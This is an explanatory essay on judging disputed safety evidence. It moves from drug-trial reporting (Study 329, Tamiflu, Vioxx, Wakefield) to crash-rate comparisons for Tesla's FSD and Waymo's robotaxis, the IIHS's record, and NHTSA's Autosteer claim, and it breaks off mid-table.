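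Registering a trial does little good if nobody reports the result. A 2007 American law requires companies and other researchers to report results for many trials. Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half complied, and at that time the government had never imposed a fine. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues put the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion. Missing results were still a problem for *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (2025), which dropped 31 of its 86 eligible trials because no available report gave the main result. Of the 50 trials left after all exclusions, 10 of the 15 company trials were positive, compared with 15 of the 35 led by academic or other investigators. The gap is in the usual direction, but chance could easily produce one of that size in so few trials.

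### Study 329

Outsiders have corrected some of the record by checking the original documents. In 2001 a psychiatry journal published Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in 275 depressed adolescents. The paper called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective". The drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham (later part of GlaxoSmithKline, or GSK), had paid for the trial. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on documents released in a lawsuit, a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft, with limited input from the academics named on the paper. The drug's maker then sent the paper to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to teenagers.

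The trial had failed on the outcomes in its protocol. In 2008 the Australian psychiatrist Jon Jureidini and two co-authors counted at least 27 outcome measures in the company's documents. Paroxetine beat the placebo on four of them, none of which was among the eight in the original plan.

Jureidini later joined the team behind *Restoring Study 329* (2015), which reanalysed the trial from the company's own data. Patients' scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 9.1 on placebo, differences small enough to be due to chance. Patients on paroxetine also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The original investigators had recorded some of these events under milder names. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the reanalysts reclassified some events from labels such as "mood lability" to suicidality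 after reading the forms doctors had filled in for each patient. They had those forms for only 34% of the patients, so their count of harms may still be incomplete.

Doshi (2015), an editor at the journal that published the reanalysis, called the reanalysis team independent. The team was independent of GSK, but one of its members, Jureidini, had been attacking the trial for years, and his reputation was at stake. The reanalysis deserves trust mainly because it used the company's data and the trial's original plan, so GSK was in a good position to expose any mistake.

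The journal that published the original paper has been slow to act. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for teenagers. The paper carried no warning until 2025, when the journal added an "expression of concern" shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. By then other papers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the journal's review was still unfinished.

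### The Tamiflu reports

The dispute over Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic, was from the start about access to trial data. A Cochrane team had accepted that the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that this conclusion depended on a company-funded article that pooled ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full. The team asked the manufacturer, Roche, for its clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators describing a trial's plan, conduct and results. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes how the team tried and failed to get them.

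The team eventually succeeded, and in April 2014 it released 107 full reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, according to a timeline from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford. In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) used these reports instead of journal articles. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, which had been a main reason for stockpiling it.

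Full access to the trial reports narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016) says that both camps accepted that oseltamivir (Tamiflu) had a benefit of up to a day, but still disagreed about how it worked. The reports could settle how the drug affected the patients in the trials, but most of those patients were otherwise healthy, and no trial had tested whether it saved severely ill patients. Observational studies, in which doctors rather than chance decide who gets the drug, suggested that it did. The article recommended keeping the stockpiles, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend the drug.

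Study reports are generally more complete than journal articles, not only for Tamiflu. German government advisers checked whether documents gave full information on 12 basic items, such as how a trial assigned patients and what side effects it found. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the study reports were complete on 90% of items, entries in trial registers on 51% and journal articles on 46%.

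### When critics raised the alarm

Critics of drug companies have a mixed record, and Vioxx is their clearest success. Merck began selling the painkiller in 1999 as easier on the stomach than older drugs. In 2000 it published a large trial in which patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could tell whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. In 2001 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and two colleagues warned in a medical journal that Vioxx might be the cause. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after another of its own trials found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

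The main warning sign about Merck's drug Vioxx was in print by 2000, but the published count left out three heart attacks among patients on the drug, as the journal's editors announced in 2005. The record is therefore a little more complicated than the claim in a ProMarket article that Merck hid the danger. Merck also kept running trials with little scientific purpose. Oostrom quotes its chief scientist describing one Vioxx trial as one of a set of "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

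Study 329 helped make Nissen's next warning possible. New York's attorney general had sued GSK in 2004 over its paroxetine trials, and the settlement required the company to post summaries of its trial results online. Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski used the summaries to examine rosiglitazone, GSK's diabetes drug. In 2007 they pooled 42 trials and reported that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The estimate was based on only 158 heart attacks among about 28,000 patients, and its margin of error ran from 3% to 98%. Other analysts combined the same rare events by different methods and found smaller and less certain increases.

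The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, and European regulators suspended it. The FDA then asked for an outside check of a large GSK trial that had found no overall increase in heart attacks. After a team at Duke University confirmed that result, the agency lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. In 2020, however, Joshua Wallach and colleagues analyzed individual patients' records and found a raised risk of heart failure. They also found an increase in heart attacks, but it was smaller than Nissen's and could have been due to chance. Whether or not the warning was right, it led the FDA in 2008 to begin asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the drugs did not endanger the heart, and some of the trials that followed found drugs that protected it.

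Andrew Wakefield's study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was a much worse failure. In 1998 Wakefield and 12 co-authors described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, and reported that the parents of eight linked the onset to the vaccine. The paper gave no rate of the same problems among unvaccinated children for comparison. It also could not give a figure for exposure, because the children were a few referrals from among the millions who had received the vaccine. Even an honest version of the study could have done little more than raise the question of whether the vaccine was linked to these problems.

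In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had been working for a lawyer who was preparing a case against the vaccine's makers. Deer later put Wakefield's fees from the litigation at more than £400,000. Some of the 12 children's families were involved in the litigation, and the paper disclosed none of this. Deer also compared the paper with the children's medical records and found that it had misreported their histories. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and British regulators struck Wakefield off the medical register for serious professional misconduct, though he has denied fraud. Much larger studies have since found no link. A 2019 Danish study by Anders Hviid and colleagues followed more than 650,000 children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine.

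## Why do crash rates for self-driving cars differ so much?

Unlike Wakefield's paper, safety reports on self-driving cars usually give a figure for exposure and a comparison rate. Their results still differ widely, mostly because their producers choose different exposure figures and comparison rates. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that cars using the company's driving software were ten times safer than human drivers. In February 2026 Waymo's safety chief told the US Senate that its cars had "10 times fewer" crashes causing serious injury or worse, as Shepardson reported in *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (2026). Waymo has much better evidence for its claim than Tesla has.

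The crash rates also cover different products. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis without a human driver.

### How Tesla got from three to ten

Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for a Reuters examination published in May 2026, and ten of them called the company's statistics misleading marketing.

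The largest error was comparing two different kinds of crash. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed. For everyone else, it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Suppose that over the same distance, ordinary cars have ten tow-away crashes, three of them with airbag deployments, while Teslas using the software have one airbag crash. Tesla's method would show ordinary cars crashing ten times as often, but counting only airbag crashes would show them crashing three times as often. Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician now at the University of Michigan, compared airbag crashes in the real data and found that Teslas travelled about three times as far between them as other cars. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Tesla could have made the same comparison, because the federal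 data include airbag deployments.

Tesla's figure of ten also included miles driven with Autopilot, an older and simpler system meant for highways, where cars cover long distances and crash less often. Tesla dropped those miles in November 2025 and began claiming that FSD was seven times safer, or had about 85% fewer crashes. But it kept the airbag mismatch, and if that still inflates the result about threefold, the corrected figure would be a little over two. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions.

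### Why three isn't a valid estimate either

Benedetti told Reuters that his result did not mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old. Newer cars of all makes are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking, so some of the advantage would appear in any new car.

It is hard to say how much vehicle age affects these comparisons. An insurance study that Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re suggests a fairly small effect. It found that Waymo's taxis had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 86% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Those two figures imply that the newer human-driven vehicles had only about 14% fewer claims than average. The same calculation gives about 20% for injury claims. Tesla's comparison uses airbag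 crashes rather than insurance claims, so age could matter more there.

The kind of road matters too. Suppose every car has three airbag crashes per ten million miles on city streets and one on highways. Cars that do 70% of their driving in cities will have 2.4 crashes per ten million miles, and cars that do 40% there will have 1.8. The second group looks 25% safer, even though all the cars are equally safe on the same kind of road. According to Tesla reports cited by Motorhead, city driving made up 42% of FSD miles in October 2026, up from 36% in November 2025. Drivers can also switch the software off when traffic gets complicated, and research cited by Reuters shows that they often do this with similar systems. The miles driven with the software on are then easier than average, even on the same kind of road.

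Tesla counts a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on at the time or had switched off within the previous five seconds. The US government makes companies report crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. If a driver takes over from a car heading into danger and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's count would leave out the crash. This may be one of the smaller flaws, since a person who has been steering for 25 seconds is responsible for much of what happens next, but outsiders can't measure its effect without Tesla's records.

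One bias probably makes Tesla look worse. Police never hear about some crashes by human drivers, whereas a modern Tesla can transmit a record of its own airbag deployments. Correcting for the unreported crashes would raise the human crash rate and improve Tesla's rate relative to it.

Even if all of this were corrected for perfectly, the crash rate would still measure the driver and the software together. When a driver grabs the wheel and prevents a collision, that mile still counts as a safe one for FSD. A useful study would compare the same drivers, in the same cars and on the same roads, with and without supervised FSD. Tesla has the data to do this but keeps its crash records secret. US senators have asked the company for proof of the tenfold claim, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

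Tesla has used its ratio to claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 American lives a year. This claim assumes that every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, is replaced by an FSD-equipped Tesla at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

Tesla separately announced in July 2026 that its small robotaxi service had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). Human drivers around Austin, where the service began, have about 1.4 injury crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways. At that rate, average drivers would have a 58% chance of covering 380,000 miles without being in an injury crash. Tesla also decides which incidents count as "notable".

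Some evidence against Tesla has similar problems. Reuters interviewed nine former employees who had labelled video from cars using FSD. Several described near misses with pedestrians or failures to stop for school buses, and seven said they would not trust the system to drive them. Reuters did not see the videos. The accounts are good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen, because managers assigned the clips and one team specialised in near misses.

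Motorhead's headline claims more than its main evidence supports. The post reports that airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose 186% on city streets, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026, and 160% on highways, to 536. It also reports that crashes grew faster than miles driven. This suggests that Tesla's record has worsened, but it may still be no worse than that of human drivers. More city driving would also raise the crash rate even if the software had stayed the same.

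### How Waymo calculates its comparison rate

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury reported and 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

The human crash rate used for comparison comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo then weights the human rate by where its cars drive within each county, so a crowded city centre where people crash more often counts for more if its taxis do most of their driving there. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated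 32% that go unreported.

That last adjustment makes Waymo look slightly better. It raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67, which increases Waymo's advantage from 74% to 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes and still finds 82% fewer than human drivers have.

The 95% figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

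Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed journals. The latest paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Reviewers have not vetted the figures for the other 215 million or so miles. But anyone can download Waymo's mileage and a list that matches each crash to its entry in the federal records, and repeat the calculation.

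Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. The human crash rate it uses includes drunk drivers and old cars, for example, and does not account for the time of day. Waymo also reports no separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough. Human drivers in the same areas would average about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

### An outside count

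The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of Waymo's crashes in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. At the time, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so the researchers couldn't simply count the reports.

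The three researchers read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They tried to ignore the cost of a driverless car's sensors, which a light bump can ruin. They counted a crash if at least two of them agreed it belonged, and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

| Stage of the count, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number left |
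|---|---|
| Reports from all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

Of the 736 crashes, 22% passed the test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's own researchers had earlier reported a smaller difference over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, with a rate of police-reported crashes 55% lower than that of human drivers.

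The result depends heavily on the coders' judgement. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes among the 736, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human one. If they had counted only the 25 they were sure about and dropped the 39 marked "maybe", it would have been 88% lower. Both extremes are unreasonable, because the first compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with the crashes people chose to report, and the second leaves out every doubtful crash. Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if the coders had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

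A check in the paper suggests that they did dismiss some. Police had some involvement in 68% of the crashes the coders marked as reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they rejected. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their method was, if anything, biased against driverless cars. But they rejected so many crashes that 16% of them is a large number. By these percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and their rate would be 59% below the human rate. This is only a rough check, since police involvement doesn't always mean that an officer filed a crash report, but most of the advantage remains.

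The analysis was independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. It would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to create the whole difference in crash rates. Missing crash reports are a more realistic worry, because regulators caught another robotaxi company, Cruise, failing to report fully how one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. Waymo would risk serious legal trouble by hiding crashes, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it has reported them all.

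Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on the RAVE checklist for studies of this kind. Sharing a method with the company doesn't make the method wrong, but it makes the two analyses less independent than if each team had started from scratch.

### Why San Francisco and Austin look different

The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco look much better.

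| San Francisco | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes, 2022–2024 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| IIHS, injury crashes, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

The main disagreement is over how often human drivers crash. Waymo's injury rate for human drivers is more than five times the IIHS's. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate falls to about 4.6, which is still more than three times the IIHS's. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography. Waymo's cars drove mainly within San Francisco, and the company weighted its human rate towards the places where they drove most. The IIHS used a wider urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places, where driving may be easier.

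Police records may explain why the institute found a reduction of only 35% for all crashes but 76% for crashes with injuries. In the San Francisco area, more than half of the recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Part of the reason is that Arizona records crashes with at least $300 in damage, while California's threshold is $1,000. But the San Francisco share is also higher than in Los Angeles, where the same state rules apply. This suggests that many minor crashes around San Francisco are never recorded, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. The 76% figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, although Waymo had only five injury crashes in the institute's count.

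In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers according to the paper, or 4% higher according to the institute's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The difference means almost nothing because Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. With one fewer, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

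### What critics say about Waymo

In February 2026 the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee about Waymo's statistics. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that the group had analysed the company's federal filings and found no passengers in 45% of its crashes. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so the group argued that Waymo's low injury rate might be weak evidence of how well its cars drive.

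The IIHS data support the observation. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's count, 31 were empty. Nobody was hurt in 25 of those 31 crashes, compared with 18 of the 33 in which someone was aboard. But the effect is too small to explain Waymo's advantage. Of the 64 crashes, 21 had an injury or an unknown outcome, which is 75% below the rate for human drivers. If the empty cars had had such crashes as often as the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29, still 66% below the human rate. Hawkins also quotes Waymo's reply that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars do not reduce its count of airbag crashes.

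The group has a stronger point when it says that the purpose of a taxi is to carry people. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, dividing all its crashes by only the occupied miles would put its crash rate 37% below the human rate instead of 68%. Nobody outside the company can do this calculation properly, because Waymo doesn't publish its occupied miles. It's also unclear which human miles would make a fair comparison, since a taxi driver looking for a fare has no passenger either. For a city, the effect on safety depends on the journey that a robotaxi replaces. If the passenger would otherwise have driven, the trip probably prevents crashes, but if they would have walked or caught a bus, it may add to them.

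The letter also said that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers, which could mean that Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise the people behind them. The number of times other cars hit a Waymo from behind per mile is a better test of this than the share of crashes, because a car that avoided every other kind of crash would have a rear-end share of 100%. Teoh and colleagues found that this rate was 40% lower than for human drivers, although the sample was so small that chance could explain the difference. Waymo's larger and more recent data show 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where average drivers would have had 169.

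The campaign group's 80% figure doesn't match the institute's count either. The institute found that front-to-rear crashes made up 30% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes and 31% of human drivers'. The group may have used newer reports or included many trivial bumps.

Shaun Kildare, the group's research director, called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" beside the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. This is a good objection to any claim about deaths but a weak one for most kinds of crash, because the precision of a comparison depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller group has had, and hardly at all on its share of national traffic. The IIHS recorded no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate there would have been only about one in 50 million miles, so zero was quite likely even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers. The institute's data on cyclists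 has the same problem. Waymo vehicles were in crashes with three cyclists, which is slightly above the human rate, but the margin of error runs from 62% below that rate to nearly four times as high.

Other critics, such as Streetsblog USA in *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), think the average driver is too easy a standard. Teoh and colleagues partly agree. Their human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and they write that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". The comparison tests whether replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes.

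Critics also make mistakes with rates. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first makes robotaxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

The critics' best objection is that self-driving cars can do harm without crashing. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. In July the head of NHTSA warned developers about "a disturbing trend" of driverless cars interfering with police, ambulances and fire trucks, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Waymo cars have also driven past school buses as children got on and off. Delaying an ambulance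 could kill someone but would rarely appear in crash statistics, whether Waymo or the IIHS compiled them. Nobody has good figures for how often human drivers do the same things, so critics can't say how large the omitted hazard is.

### What the federal order collects

Nearly all of this evidence depends on NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as FSD. NHTSA designed it mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, so the records are hard to use for measuring crash rates.

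Several companies may report the same crash, and one company may file repeated updates. The reports give the worst injury in a crash but not the number of people hurt. They also don't distinguish between a remote worker who steers a car and one who only advises it. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the minimum property damage for a reportable crash closer to the threshold police use, so researchers should have hundreds fewer reports of minor scrapes to read. The change will also make crash counts from before and after that date hard to compare.

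Companies can black out parts of their reports. Nearly all the descriptions in the IIHS study had redactions, and some were entirely blank. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three deaths in federal filings but found that redactions limited what the public could learn about them. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), state and local rules add further records that can't be compared directly because their definitions differ.

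The most serious gap is that the order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but a company with a bad crash rate can keep its mileage private. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving.

In one study, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes, 38 of them in 2023, the year the company took its cars off the road. Waymo's had 16 that year, in 9.1 million miles. The researchers had no comparable mileage for Cruise, so they couldn't calculate whether its cars were more dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers.

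## How good is the record of outside vehicle-safety analysts?

The IIHS, which made the outside count of Waymo's crashes, has published safety numbers for decades, long enough for later evidence to confirm or contradict some of them. Much smaller outsiders have exposed a bad government statistic and a large fraud. Others have raised alarms that official investigations did not support.

### What insurers get for their money

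Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 to support other people's safety work. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it became a research body about a decade later under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. Insurers still provide all of its money, so no carmaker pays for its ratings. IIHS's *Membership* explains that more than 100 companies share the budget in proportion to their premiums, so a small insurer has little leverage over its findings.

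Insurers pay less when crashes are rarer or milder, and in that respect they want what drivers want. Their interests diverge when an insurer can save money by paying an injured person less. The institute's low-speed bumper tests, which it ran from 1992 to 2010, can help insurers do this. On its membership page, the institute recommends the test reports to insurers when a claimed injury doesn't seem to fit the damage to the car. Some of those claims are false, but people can also be hurt in cars that look almost undamaged.

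### Do the crash tests predict deaths?

The institute's best-known numbers are its crash-test ratings, which run from "good" to "poor". If the tests measure something real, people in cars rated good should die less often on the road.

In the side test, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the car at 31 miles per hour. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) compared the ratings with federal records of real side crashes from 2000 to 2009. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, it found that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. All the cars had side airbags, so airbags alone can't explain the difference.

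The evidence for the frontal tests is more mixed. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, but not in every group. In head-on crashes between similar vehicles, one rated good and the other poor, the driver of the better one had 74% lower odds of dying. Across all types of crash between such pairs, the odds were 34% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports a 12% reduction for a newer test, in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the obstacle.

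The institute did those studies of its own ratings. Harless and Hoffer (2007) provided an outside check in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk*. Cautious people may choose cars with good ratings, which would make the ratings look more useful than they are. Harless and Hoffer therefore compared versions of the same model with different test results, since similar people would drive both. The institute's frontal ratings predicted deaths in cars but not in trucks, though few models had gone through its test twice.

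The institute's estimates of its own impact are less convincing. IIHS (2026) announced that vehicle improvements spurred by its tests had saved nearly 50,000 lives, a return of almost 900 times the $600 million that insurers had contributed. The estimate comes from *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, by Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), the last of whom is the institute's chief operating officer. They calculated how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles rated good had never risen above its starting level. This method credits the institute with every improvement on its tests, including any that carmakers would have made anyway.

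Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the tests from other causes. They left out many vehicles without side airbags or stability control, and calculated deaths separately for people with and without seat belts, because belt use was lower in the worse-rated vehicles. Accounting for belt use cut the total from 52,937 to 48,352, the lowest of their five estimates. They also argue that the government's comparable tests mostly came too early or too late to explain the gains. But a federal report in 2024 credited almost no lives to either testing programme, because it had already counted the underlying improvements to vehicles. The ratings help buyers choose safer cars, but 48,352 probably overstates what the tests themselves achieved.

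### The one-third forecast

Forecasts are harder to get right than crash tests. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) estimated that automation might prevent only about a third of crashes if self-driving cars drove too much like people. Researchers sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes serious enough for a tow truck and an ambulance. They assumed that automation would prevent the 23% due only to failures of perception and the 10% in which the driver was incapacitated, for example drunk or asleep. The other two thirds involved errors such as speeding or misjudging a gap. The researchers argued that those crashes might still happen unless developers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

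Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* summarised the finding as a prediction that robot cars "will prevent about 34% of accidents", then gave the condition for that prediction. It also quoted a reply from Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, which compared the estimate to saying that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round. PAVE (2020) pointed out that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, behaviour that caused 38% of crashes according to the study. Adding those crashes to the 34% gives 72%. PAVE made its own mistake by describing the 34% as a share of road deaths, when the study had counted crashes.

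The industry's figure has held up better. In 2026 the IIHS itself found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. The comparison is loose, because the 2020 study was about roads with only self-driving cars, while human drivers still hit Waymo's cars. A self-driving car that imitated human risk-taking might still do as badly as the institute feared. But the institute's estimate of one third now looks much too low for what a careful developer can achieve.

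Insurers may have had a reason to like the low estimate, since people who ride in robotaxis instead of owning cars don't buy car insurance. But the institute published the Waymo result, which insurers would have had the same reason to dislike.

### Red-light cameras

Insurers save money if red-light cameras prevent injuries, while cities and drivers pay for the cameras. The institute has promoted them for years, and in 2011 it reported that they had cut the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes in 14 large cities by nearly a quarter.

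Langland-Orban, Pracht and Large (2012), in *Counterpoint*, called the study logically flawed and accused the institute of a financial conflict of interest. They argued that its model showed a 25% higher rate of such deaths in cities with cameras. But they reported that these cities had higher rates before they had cameras. Cities with the worst problem are the most likely to buy cameras, so the higher rate doesn't show that cameras cause deaths. Their complaint that the institute chose its cities badly is more serious, because a place with an unusually bad record tends to improve whatever it does.

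Houston provided a better test when its voters ended a red-light camera programme at 66 intersections in 2010. *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel, 2020) describes how the economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher compared those intersections with others in the city before and after the vote. Without the cameras, angle collisions rose by about 26% and all other collisions fell by 19%, with no clear change in the total. Accounting for the severity of injuries did not change that conclusion.

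Evidence from more places is more favorable to the institute. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, a systematic review, found that cameras cut injury crashes by 20% but raised rear-end crashes by 19%. IIHS acknowledges the rise in *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) but says rear-end crashes are less severe. The institute may well be right about cameras, but studies that insurers did not fund deserve more weight on this subject.

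### The 40% that came from missing miles

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month and closed it in January 2017. In its closing report, the agency said that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, repeated the figure, and a Bloomberg headline called Autopilot "vindicated".

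NHTSA had not published any of the crash and mileage data it received from Tesla. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017 and sued that June. The agency refused, saying that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion went against the agency, the government handed over the data in November 2018, 677 days after making its safety claim.

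By then NHTSA had already backed away from the 40% figure. When Tesla cited it after another fatal crash in 2018, the agency called its own analysis a "cursory comparison" (Insurance Journal, 2018) and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked. NHTSA had compared cars before and after they received the software, without checking whether drivers were using it.

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) describes a worse problem with the data. Comparing crash rates before and after installation requires knowing how far each car had driven when it received the software. Tesla's data gave the exact figure for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, or 13%.

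| Mileage information | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| No installation reading; NHTSA assumed Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| Readings some distance before and after installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
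| First reading some time after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
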